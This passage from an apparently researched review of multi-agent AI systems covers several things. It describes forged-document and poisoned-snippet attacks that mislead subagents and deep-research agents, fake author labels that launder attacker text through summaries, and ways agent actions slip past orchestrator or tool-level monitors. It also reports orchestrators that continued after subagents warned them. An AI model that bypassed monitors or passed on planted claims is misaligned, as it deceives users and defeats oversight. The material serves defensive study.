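| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction without flaws | 180 | – | 180 | – |

When GPT-5.6-sol read the sources itself, it accepted the plain correction notice 172 times and never accepted the archivist's note or the repeated sources, so delegation could hardly make the correction results worse. Delegation did harm when the subagent missed a forgery that the orchestrator would have caught. When the forged correction had no visible flaws, almost every reader accepted it, which is reasonable.

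Wang and Mannby's headline figure for orchestrators reading alone, two errors in 1,080 trials, covers only the combinations in which the orchestrators did well. Adding the other flawed forgeries, including those in a small test program that the researchers wrote, gives 331 errors in 1,980 trials, or about 17 percent. So a strong model does not reliably detect forgeries in general. The experiment shows how much delegation weakens detection in cases where a strong model reading alone is reliable.

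That loss was even larger in the researchers' own program. Orchestrators were never misled by the repeated sources in 540 trials where they read the evidence themselves, but they made 553 errors in 900 trials where weaker subagents did the reading. In small follow-up tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, orchestrators again made no errors when reading directly, but made 8 to 14 errors in 20 trials when they delegated.

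### What Haiku's reports left out

Claude Code records what a subagent sends back, so Wang and Mannby could check the reports for mentions of the missing provenance. Opus 5 mentioned it in all 180 runs when it opened the stacked forgeries itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96.

Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 runs (64 percent) in which the report omitted this warning, and in 21 of the 96 runs (22 percent) in which the report included it. The missing warning explains only some of these errors, because even the lower rate is far above the 1 in 180 for direct reading. Opus 5 evidently gave less weight to a flaw that Haiku described than to one it found itself.

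The archivist's note complicates the explanation further. Opus 5 commented on the note's provenance in 179 direct readings and Haiku in only 55 reports, so even more warnings were lost. But the orchestrator's error rate was 13 percent without the warning and 7 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warnings were also not randomly assigned. Haiku may have left them out mainly when a forgery had convinced it, and its report might then have been more persuasive in other ways.

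As a second cause, Wang and Mannby suggest that an orchestrator checks less when it delegates. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns with its tools when it read the stacked files and 3.2 when it delegated. They also found that the attack did not carry over to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one quick search. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI security agents, fits this explanation. Its most effective false write-ups tended to concern outside software and the behaviour of running programs, which the agents found hardest to check.

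The turn counts are weak evidence for this, as Wang and Mannby acknowledge. In Claude Code, the orchestrator had lost its file tools, so it could only have checked the original by sending another subagent. In an ordinary session it would keep those tools, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would use them.

The instructions also differed. An orchestrator that read the files itself had to choose between two named candidates, while a subagent was usually asked to summarise what the files said about a subject. A reader who knows the choice is between Lorn and Cole has more reason to compare the documents. The researchers could give both readers the same wording only in their own program.

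### How much an orchestrator trusts a report

In a simulated version without files, Wang and Mannby built a chain in which an attacker misled a worker, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, the model that writes the final answer. They tested five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker had misled the worker, the aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. When the aggregators also received the source, they again made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were as corrupted as before.

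The figure of 751 in 757 is weak evidence that the aggregators were gullible, because they had only one report about a made-up fact and nothing to compare it with. A careful human editor given the same report would also have got the answer wrong or refused to answer. The result shows that a model's intelligence can't make up for evidence it hasn't seen. The fall to zero is a best case, because the aggregators received the genuine source. An orchestrator that opens a real folder may find the forgeries alongside the genuine source.

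Whether a model accepts a report also depends on how it arrives. Wang and Mannby gave models the same forged report, byte for byte, either as a subagent's result or as a message from a peer. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85 percent) as a subagent's result and in 18 of 39 (46 percent) as a peer's message. With only 39 trials, the true rate for peer messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 61 percent, still well below 85 percent.

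A likely reason is that models normally treat the output of a search or a calculation as fact, and a subagent's result comes back through the same channel. A message from a peer looks more like an opinion. This puts a hierarchy at a disadvantage regardless of how many agents read the evidence. The advantage for peers is modest, though, since they still passed on the false claim nearly half the time.

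Misleading labels can have a similar effect. In a run described by Mao and colleagues, a subagent was falsely labeled as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator had this subagent install an add-on, asked no other agent to check the add-on, and relied on safety assurances that the recorded evidence contradicted.

### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that it is, and two of their comparisons seem to support this. With the archivist's note, Claude Code made 20 errors and Haiku alone made 22, while Codex made 44 and GPT-5.6-terra alone made 58. The mixed-model test by Naik and colleagues also seems to support their conclusion, since a strong orchestrator gave little protection when the database agent was weak.

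The results for the stacked forgery do not fit this pattern. Haiku, the weakest agent, made 136 errors alone, while the system with Haiku as the reader made only 75. That is still far more than Opus 5 made when reading for itself. Either the orchestrator caught some of the forgeries from Haiku's reports, or Haiku did better when summarising than when choosing an answer.

The match on the archivist's note is also looser than it looks from the totals. Haiku alone got 22 facts wrong and the full system got 20 wrong, but only 5 facts were in both groups. Some of this mismatch is randomness, since two measurements of the same fact disagreed 13.0 percent of the time. Noise of that size can't explain the difference between 1 error and 75, but it makes the closeness of 20 and 22 poor evidence that the system inherits its reader's error rate.

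It is also hard to predict which agent will be the weakest. In the simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer 91 percent of the time after seeing a forged document, while Haiku 4.5 did so only 26 percent of the time. When a peer merely asserted the wrong answer, Opus 5 always kept the correct one, but Haiku 4.5 abandoned it 28 percent of the time. The researchers report that errors in their file-reading program rose steadily as the subagent got weaker, but even there gpt-oss-20b led to more errors (148) than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo (118). A company that ranked its models by price or general ability could therefore choose the wrong one to read the evidence.

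A different design can keep one bad agent from deciding the outcome. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) give each part of a task to several agents and select the answer most similar in meaning to a large enough group of the others. This withstood every attack they tried, including attacks designed against it, as long as most of the agents in a group were honest. But the protection also depends on the honest agents being right. If five copies of Haiku read the same forged files, they may well agree on a false answer.

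A system's safety depends on how well the agent that reads a source can judge it, and on whether any later agent can go back to that source. A moderately good agent can undo the work of a much better orchestrator if it is the only one to read the evidence, whereas a weak agent may do little harm if it only formats the final answer.

How often real systems have a weak reader in that position depends on their settings. Wang and Mannby say that each product starts the cheaper subagent by default, but the companies' documentation doesn't support this for current versions. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code's built-in subagent for searching files always ran on Haiku until version 2.1.198. It now uses the main conversation's model, up to Opus. Anthropic made that change around the start of July, about three weeks before it added Opus 5 to the product (Anthropic, 2026),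 so Opus 5 did not use a Haiku reader to search files by default.

Codex subagents likewise inherit the main agent's model unless someone chooses another. But OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6-terra for quick scans and reviews of large files, so a cost-conscious user might well set up the tested pairing. A gap can also arise by default between two top models. When a subscriber's main conversation runs on Claude Fable, Anthropic runs the search subagent on Opus. Nobody has tested whether that smaller gap matters.

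### Poisoned pages in deep research

Wang and Mannby gave their forgeries flaws that only a careful reader would catch, but a false claim on the open web may have no such flaw. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies systems that, like Anthropic's Research, split a question into many searches. An attacker can't predict those searches, but the researchers noticed that differently worded questions on one topic often led to the same few pages that anyone can write on, especially Reddit threads.

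The researchers tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with 176 questions on 11 topics. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the snippet from one frequently used page, without posting anything online. The added words recommended something that doesn't exist, such as a restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca. One Co-STORM report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page whose snippet they had altered.

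| System | Planted text reached the system | Report named the fake item | Named it when the text had arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

When the systems received whole Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end, the passage made up at most 4 percent of the text they retrieved. They still named the fake item in 30 to 53 percent of the reports for which they received the passage. In a separate test with 460 questions about health supplements, Co-STORM received the planted text 99 times and named a nonexistent compound in 46 of the 460 reports (10 percent).

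The Sol Azteca report kept some provenance by linking to the right page. But readers can't tell from the link that the recommendation came from one anonymous comment, and the summary's wording suggests that many people share the opinion. To judge the claim, readers need to know who on the page made it and whether anyone agreed.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare these systems with a single agent, so their results don't show that dividing the work made the problem worse. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not attack commercial products and only counted those products' citations. Pages from the user-written sites they tracked made up 12.1 percent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent in OpenAI's equivalent, so exposure may vary greatly between products.

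*FORGE* (2026) describes how the first documents a research system finds shape its plan for further searches, so one false document can lead it to more false ones. Several sources in the final report may then agree only because the first one determined what the system looked for.

One common filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the planted text was more fluent than what real users had written, so this filter would have removed the wrong passages. Comparing finished reports with clean ones also failed, because only a sentence or two had changed. Blocking sites with user-written content stopped the attack and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score captures what a report loses without first-hand experience from ordinary people.

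### Getting the source back to the orchestrator

In the real coding product, Wang and Mannby tried three defences, with 40 runs each. Without any defence, the system made 15 errors. It made 3 when a verifier required the subagent to quote the original record, and 1 when the verifier was only told that the files might be unreliable. It made none when the orchestrator was told to read the original record directly.

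Plain suspicion thus worked about as well as checking the source, which counts against the view that missing evidence explains everything. Perhaps a warning makes a weak reader look for flaws that it can find but normally ignores. But with 40 runs each, 1 and 3 errors are too close to show that either remedy is better or that they are equally good. The comparison also counts only how often agents accepted the forgery. A suspicious agent might also reject genuine corrections, which archives and companies often issue. In the simulated tests, a verifier that quoted the source protected all three models, while one that only stated the right answer protected two.

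Asking a subagent to quote its evidence has an advantage over asking it to describe that evidence, because it can copy a suspicious date without noticing anything wrong. A request for evidence may achieve little. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents in chains of eight each played one round of a game with hidden rules and left the next player a note of up to 300 characters. Telling them to record their evidence in the notes hardly improved the results. Letting them consult the full record of earlier rounds, instead of only the last note and their own round, recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest. An orchestrator that passes summaries of summaries between subagents may lose information in the same way.

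Developers can also record each claim's provenance in separate fields. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims with no known support through five small models in a row. When the models exchanged only text, 31 percent of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. With fields for the source, the evidence and the degree of support, 96 percent did. The fields keep agents from embellishing a claim, but they don't make it true, so a forged claim would also arrive intact, with whatever source the first agent to read it had recorded.

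The software around a model can lose the reliable record of who wrote what before the model summarises the text. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested coding agents that have a model summarise the conversation when they run out of context space. Five programs first turned the conversation into plain text, with a label before each message naming its author. When an attacker put a fake label in a file, the summary recorded the attacker's words as the user's in 87 to 100 percent of trials. The attack never worked on four other programs, which kept each message's author in a separate field. Their summaries often still included the attacker's command, but as something the agent had read in a document.

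For the five vulnerable programs, Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares everything the summary attributes to the user with what the user typed. It caught 77 percent of the false attributions and wrongly relabeled 2 percent of legitimate content. The check needs only an original record kept by the software, and doesn't have to judge whether a statement is true or a request is safe.

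## How a central check catches errors and adds its own

Most mistakes in a multi-agent system are accidental. A subagent misreads its assignment, adds up a column wrongly or contradicts what another subagent found. An orchestrator that reads every report may notice these mistakes before the user does. But it can also divide the task badly, give a part to the wrong subagent or overrule a correct report, so a central check helps only if it removes more errors than it adds.

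### Results with matched compute

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with independent, hierarchical, peer-to-peer and hybrid teams. The first version of their study, from December 2025, had 180 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one set of tasks. A later revision has 260 configurations and six sets of tasks.

Every arrangement had the same tools and a similar budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt in the first version. This keeps a team from winning just by using more tokens, but the check then uses tokens that could have gone into the work. A hierarchy took 27.7 turns on average, which leaves about 170 tokens per turn, compared with 7.2 turns and about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent. A company willing to pay for a larger budget might get more out of an orchestrator than these results suggest.

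The benefit depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis questions, the hierarchy raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, because separate agents could look into revenue, costs and market trends at the same time. On PlanCraft, a test in which agents craft items in Minecraft, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than the single agent. The single agent succeeded in 56.8 percent of attempts, the hybrid in 34.6, the peers in 33.2, the hierarchy in 28.2 and the independent agents in 17.0. Each crafting step changes the inventory available for the next, so agents can do little of the work in parallel.

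The revision added two sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, every multi-agent arrangement again averaged below the single agent across nine models, although three of the four gaps were under three percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, which uses command-line tasks, the hierarchy averaged 27.8 percent, the single agent 34.4 percent, and independent agents, with nobody checking them, 35.0 percent. Each model attempted only 20 tasks per set, so these gaps could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that adding an orchestrator reliably helps.

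Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from the arrangement, the language model's ability and features of the task. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. The first version, with four sets of tasks, reached 0.513. The statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations on familiar tasks. For three newer language models, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid would perform best.

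### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The study's best-known numbers are its error amplification factors, which compare each arrangement with a single agent. The table lists them with the average success rates from the first version. The last row shows each arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| | Single agent | Independent | Hierarchical | Peer-to-peer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
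| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Tasks failed, relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The independent agents failed only 1.18 times as often as the single agent, not 17.2 times, although the first version defined the factor as a relative failure probability, *E*(team) / *E*(single agent). No arrangement could have reached 17.2 on that measure. A team can't fail more than 100 percent of its tasks, so the single agent would have had to fail less than 5.8 percent of the time, and it failed 53.4 percent.

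The same paper gives another figure for independent agents, an increase in errors of just 4.6 percent. That one comes from a quantity called error absorption,

(*E*(single agent) − *E*(team)) / *E*(single agent),

where *E* is the rate of factual errors. If *E* meant the same thing in both formulas, amplification would simply be one minus absorption. The independent agents would then have a factor of 1.046. The arrangements with some form of checking, which cut factual errors by 22.7 percent on average, would have a factor of about 0.77, so they would reduce errors instead of multiplying them by four or more.

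The two sets of numbers therefore measure different things. The revision calls the amplification "trace-level", a trace being the log of an agent's steps. Most likely, the large factors concern errors in those steps, while the 4.6 percent concerns errors in the agents' final output. In a summary for Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues instead describe the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. That description doesn't fit the success rates well, since the hierarchy completed almost exactly as many tasks as the single agent despite its factor of 4.4.

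The ordering of the error amplification factors is more believable than their sizes. Teams with an orchestrator had lower factors than teams without one, and independent agents had by far the highest. Even this ordering is tentative, because when the researchers corrected for having tested 19 predictors at once, three remained significant, and none involved error amplification.

### The arithmetic of a check

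A small model makes the trade-off clearer than these factors do. Suppose a task has *n* subtasks and needs all of them done correctly. Each subagent makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others. The orchestrator detects each error with probability *d* and gets it fixed. An error then survives in a given subtask with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so all *n* subtasks come out right with probability (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ. The chance that the task fails is

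1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

With five subtasks and a 10 percent error rate in each, the task fails 41 percent of the time if nobody checks (*d* = 0). An orchestrator that catches three quarters of the errors lowers this to 12 percent.

So far the orchestrator has made no mistakes of its own. Let it ruin the whole task with probability *h*, through a bad plan or a botched final answer, whatever the subagents do. The chance of failure becomes

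1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

At *h* = 10 percent, the system in the example fails 21 percent of the time, still about half as often as without a check. The advantage disappears when *h* reaches

1 − ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *d*)))ⁿ,

which is 33 percent here. Beyond that point, the user would do better to take the five results unchecked. The break-even point moves a good deal with the other numbers. These are its values for five subtasks:

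| Subagents' error rate | Failure with no check | Break-even *h* if *d* = 0.25 | Break-even *h* if *d* = 0.5 | Break-even *h* if *d* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 12.8% | 23.7% | 33.0% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 26.1% | 44.5% | 57.7% |

When errors are rare, the break-even point is close to *n* × *p* × *d*, the average number of errors the orchestrator catches per task. Better subagents leave it fewer errors to catch, so an orchestrator that reduces total errors with weak subagents can increase them with strong ones, even if it performs as well as before.

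This agrees with the scaling study's most robust finding, that coordination brings diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, putting the small model GPT-5-nano into a hierarchy raised its success rate from 5 to 35 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 70 to 55 percent. Each rate is based on 20 tasks, and other factors, such as the divided token budget, may explain the results.

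An orchestrator can also introduce errors one subtask at a time, by rejecting correct work. If every correct result it rejects ends up wrong, the check adds more errors than it removes once the orchestrator rejects more than *pd*/(1 − *p*) of the correct results, which is 8.3 percent in the example. The threshold is low because correct results outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the orchestrator has many more chances to spoil a result than to fix one.

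### Why a factor above *n* cannot come from this model

Banu (2026) derives the same formula for failure, without the term *h*, in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a paper that compares software agents with gene networks. Banu defines amplification as the team's chance of failure divided by *p*, one agent's chance of getting one subtask wrong, and proves that it is at most *n* for independent agents and at most *n*(1 − *d*) with an orchestrator. In the five-subtask example, amplification is 4.1 for independent agents and 1.2 with an orchestrator, just under the limits of 5 and 1.25. In Banu's own example, three agents write code, each with a 10 percent error rate. The merged result fails 27.1 percent of the time, and a reviewer who catches half the errors lowers this to 14.3 percent.

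The limit holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. For *n* agents that sum is *np*, and dividing by *p* leaves *n*. This is true whether or not the errors are independent, so correlated mistakes can't raise the ratio above *n*.

Kim and colleagues used three working agents in their standard teams and at most nine in a separate test of team size. The factor of 17.2 exceeds both numbers. The hierarchy's factor of 4.4 also exceeds three, which is the bound for a standard team even if the orchestrator never catches an error. The published factors must therefore be ratios of something else. Banu accepts them as support for the ordering but warns against using them to estimate *n* or *d*. Estimating *d* is tempting because, for small *p*, the ratio of the two factors should be 1/(1 − *d*), and 17.2 / 4.4 would give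 a detection rate of 74 percent.

Banu's ratio is also easy to misread as evidence that dividing the work did harm. Its denominator is one agent's chance of failing at one subtask, so the factor of 4.1 comes from the length of the task. A lone agent that did all five subtasks, with the same independent 10 percent error rate on each, would also fail 41 percent of the time.

### Correlated errors and uneven detection

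Real subagents are often copies of one model working from one orchestrator's instructions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If one wrong subtask is enough to spoil the result, this can make the task less likely to fail. If the five subagents each still failed 10 percent of the time, but always together, the task would fail 10 percent of the time without a check, compared with 41 percent if their errors were independent.

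An ambiguous phrase in the orchestrator's instructions can make errors harder to detect. In Banu's account, the orchestrator finds errors by comparing the subagents' outputs with each other and with the task. If all five subagents misread the phrase in the same way, their outputs agree, and only the comparison with the task can expose the error. An orchestrator that wrote the phrase is poorly placed to make that comparison.

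Detection also varies with the kind of error. Kim and colleagues sorted the mistakes in their first version into four types, and the rates for independent agents and hierarchies give a rough idea of what an orchestrator removes:

| Type of error | Independent | Hierarchical | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 16.8% | 9.1% | 46% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 23.2% | 18.3% | 21% |
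| Omission of something established earlier | 24.1% | 8.3% | 66% |
| Failed coordination between agents | 0% | 1.8% | none (new errors) |

The pattern makes sense because an orchestrator holding several reports can see that two of them conflict or that one has dropped a requirement, but it can't see a rounding error without redoing the sum. If the reductions are read as detection rates, the five-subtask example fails 16 percent of the time when every error is an omission and 34 percent when every error is numerical. The reductions only approximate detection rates, since a hierarchy also gives its subagents more rounds to improve their work. Detection drops much further when the orchestrator can't see the source behind a report, as with the aggregators that repeated nearly every misled worker's error.

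The last row of the table shows a type of error that the arrangement itself creates. Its rate was 1.8 percent, which is small compared with the reductions in other errors. In the hybrid, that rate rose to 12.4 percent, and the rate of numerical errors was 26.4 percent, higher than when the agents did not communicate.

The model's remaining assumption, that *h* is unrelated to the subagents' errors, also looks doubtful. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, observed that orchestrators could often recover from a subagent's failure by changing the plan, but that each repair gave them more to keep track of. An orchestrator may therefore fail more often in runs where its subagents make more errors.

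Zhu and colleagues tracked an orchestrator's uncertainty about which of seven subagents to call next. They measured it as entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of choosing subagent *i*. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and 2.8 bits when all seven are equally likely. They fitted a curve to the entropy over the course of a run. When they replaced the subagents' outputs with correct evidence, the size of the curve's initial swing fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they inserted faulty outputs, it rose to 9.85.

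The direction of the result supports the idea that subagents' errors destabilize the orchestrator, but the numbers deserve little weight. The curve has six adjustable parameters and the main analysis covers only six steps, so a close fit is easy to get. A swing of 9.85 is also too large to be a measure of uncertainty among seven choices.

Ordinary logs are a poor basis for estimating *d* because records of failed runs contain mostly errors that nobody caught. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) contrasts this kind of observation with MAS-FIRE, a method that plants known faults and records how the system responds. Because the faults are planted, a researcher knows how many errors there were to find. MAS-FIRE's 15 fault types include "blind trust" between agents.

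### Failures that start with the plan

Zhu and colleagues built four systems to find out where failures begin. The systems were for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, and each used GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the subagents. The researchers ran the systems on several public benchmarks and labelled each failure by hand as the orchestrator's (an error in planning or in choosing a subagent) or a subagent's (an error in using a tool).

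On average, the orchestrator was responsible for 67.7 percent of the failures. The share was highest in the retrieval system, at 79.0 percent, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports or chose a poor search strategy. Even in the browsing system, where broken image links and unexpected page content caused problems for the subagents, the share was 63.8 percent. The orchestrator often lost track of the task's progress, and then either repeated steps in a loop or stopped too early.

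These percentages are shares of failures, while *h* is a share of all tasks. If a system fails half its tasks and the orchestrator causes 67.7 percent of those failures, the orchestrator spoils about 34 percent of all tasks, slightly past the break-even point in the five-subtask example. If the system fails one task in five, the orchestrator spoils about 14 percent, and the check is still clearly beneficial. So an orchestrator can cause most of a system's failures and still be well worth having.

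The labels probably also make the orchestrator look worse than it is. When the orchestrator repairs a subagent's error, that error never becomes a failure, so it isn't counted against the subagent. But if the extra repair work later confuses the orchestrator, the resulting failure is counted against the orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the result. More importantly, any arrangement requires planning. A lone agent can also choose a bad strategy or lose track of its progress, so only the failures that an orchestrator adds to those belong in *h*. The experiment had no lone agent for comparison.

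In a larger test, Zhu and colleagues tried more than 20 models as the orchestrator of seven subagents, on 679 tasks with a checkpoint at each step. They used an F1 score to measure how well each orchestrator noticed and recovered from subagents' errors. The score is high only if the orchestrator catches most real errors and raises few false alarms. Scores ranged from 25 for DeepSeek-R1 to 97 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so no single value of *d* would suit orchestrators in general.

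Good error handling did not guarantee good results. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 97 but completed 29 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5 scored 93 but completed 12 percent. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 76 and completed 36 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best completion rate, at 44 percent. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the absolute rates are probably out of date. The mismatch still fits the simple model, in which a high *d* can't make up for a high *h*.

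More reasoning made planning worse in this test. GPT-5 got 25.1 percent of steps right at a high reasoning setting and 30.2 percent at a low one. The low setting also used about 69 percent fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model's own long reasoning draws its attention away from its instructions and the subagents' reports. If so, a setting that helps a subagent solve a hard problem could make the orchestrator perform worse.

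If the orchestrator were the main bottleneck, a team should gain most from putting its best model there. Kim and colleagues tested this on 100 web research tasks by pairing a stronger and a weaker model from each company in both orders:

| Pair of models | Stronger model as orchestrator | Stronger model as subagents | Stronger model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 19% | 21% | 34% |
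| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% | 37% |

In all three pairs, the team did slightly better when the stronger model did the searching, but each gap is five points or less, small enough to be due to chance. In the OpenAI and Google pairs, using a weak model in either role caused a larger drop, which suggests that the subagents' errors and the orchestrator's mattered about equally on these tasks.

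## The argument for auditing at the orchestrator, premise by premise

So far the orchestrator has looked for mistakes in order to produce a correct answer. A company may also want to know whether its agents are doing anything they shouldn't. The orchestrator seems a natural place to check, since one record there covers the whole team. How well this works depends partly on the kind of check.

### Logs, monitors and gates

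A log is a record that someone can read later. A monitor reads the record while the agents work and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. A gate can stop an action before it takes effect. Suppose the company assistant's email agent is about to write to 40 customers about a recall. With a log, the company could find out next week who received the message. A monitor might warn an employee after the third email. A gate would hold all 40 until a person or a program approved them.

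The literature uses the word "monitor" more loosely. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a "runtime monitor" that allows or denies every request an agent makes and can take away a tool after the agent reads untrusted text. By the definitions above, that is a gate. According to *Tether* (2026), many production systems have a second model review commands before they run. That is also a gate if a refusal blocks the command. The automatic approval of plans in Claude Code's agent teams is at most a log.

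The auditor can be the orchestrator itself, judging reports as they come in, or a separate person or model that reads the orchestrator's record. Using the orchestrator takes little extra work because it already knows the task. But it is instructed to finish that task, and in tests by Triedman and colleagues, orchestrators sometimes continued after a subagent had refused or warned them. An orchestrator is also badly placed to notice a fault in its own plan. A separate auditor avoids both problems, though it can't see anything the record leaves out.

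### Four premises and an older standard

The case for auditing at the orchestrator rests on four premises:

1. Consequential activity passes through the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator's record contains enough to judge that activity.
3. What the checker reads does not corrupt it.
4. The verdict can still change the outcome.

Designers of shared computers set a stricter standard in the 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one machine when any of them might be malicious. It recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

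Any program that could skip the check counted as part of the security mechanism, so it also had to meet the other two requirements. Anderson applied this rule to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted that limit for most of the operating system, which did some of the program's work for it. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

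In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) use the term "complete mediation" for the rule that a system must check every access. They point out that the rule requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that it should make designers wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. An orchestrator that approves an assignment once and then lets the subagent take 50 actions is relying on that one check for all of them.

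A reference monitor allows or denies every request before it is carried out, so programs can't bypass it. It needs only the requester's identity, the resource requested, and the type of access. An auditor at the orchestrator has to make vaguer judgments, such as whether an email serves the user's purpose, which no list of permissions can settle. This is a good reason to want an auditor with access to more context, but it is also why the auditor is often a language model, which is much too large and opaque to meet Anderson's third requirement.

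### Actions that bypass the orchestrator

In a strict hierarchy, every assignment and report passes through the orchestrator. An auditor reading the orchestrator's messages could therefore see customer data move from the database agent's report into an instruction to the email agent, a leak that neither subagent could cause alone.

Messages between agents can expose sensitive details far more often than final answers do. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, ran tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business on systems with a coordinator and workers, and looked for sensitive details that the task didn't require. These details appeared in the final answer in 27.2 percent of runs, in messages between agents in 68.8 percent, and in at least one of answers, messages and shared memory in 68.9 percent. Someone reading only the answers would have missed about 61 percent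 of the leaking runs, while someone reading the messages would have found nearly all of them. *AgentLeak* reports that audits of final outputs miss 41.7 percent of violations, but that figure is the gap between 68.9 and 27.2, so it is a share of all runs, not of leaking runs.

The definition of a leak was strict. A typical task came with 29 sensitive details but needed only three, so a coordinator that forwarded a patient's whole file to a worker counted as leaking even if nothing left the company. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. El Yagoubi and colleagues built their software to record what agents pass to their tools, but the large-scale results don't cover this.

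That omission matters because subagents act mostly through tools, and those actions never pass through the orchestrator. The orchestrator tells the email agent to write to the customers and gets a report back that the job is done, but the 40 emails go straight from the email agent to the mail server. Even more actions bypass the orchestrator with a coding subagent, which might run hundreds of commands to complete one assignment. By Anderson's rule, every subagent with its own tool is a program that can skip the check.

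Moving the check to the tools helps, but an agent can still get around it. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where an agent calls its tools sees only the actions the agent declares. For example, a coding agent may declare that it is running a test script, which may then open a network connection. *Tether* adds that existing reference monitors for agents expect structured requests with known effects and explicit targets, which terminal commands often don't provide.

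*Kairos* therefore places its monitor at the boundary of the agent's isolated environment, where everything that enters or leaves must pass. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) instead achieves complete mediation with credentials. Agents have no standing permission to change a company's cloud systems, and every route to a change accepts only credentials from the broker. Both designs check a subagent's actions whether or not the subagent reports them to the orchestrator.

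### What a reader can tell from the record

A check at the boundary can detect that an email is leaving, but often not why. The orchestrator's record contains the user's request, the plan, the assignments and the reports. Someone with only the mail server's log could read the 40 recall notices but couldn't tell whether anyone had asked for them.

A gate at the tools can use some of this context if the software collects it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the rules can refer to the model call that produced a message, the exchange between agents that led to an action, and the approvals that came before it. The orchestrator's record alone is a weaker basis for auditing because it holds only the subagents' accounts of what they did. Those accounts can leave out the crucial detail, as Haiku's did in almost half of Wang and Mannby's runs with the combined forgeries.

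Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell from the available record whether a system is misbehaving. The closest measurement comes from research on debugging. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three systems and had experts mark the component and the step responsible for each failure. They then gave the records to an agent and asked it to find both. When the record included everything each component had read and written, the agent named the right component in 66 percent of cases and the right step in 30 percent. When it included only what the components had written, those rates fell to 54 and 17 percent.

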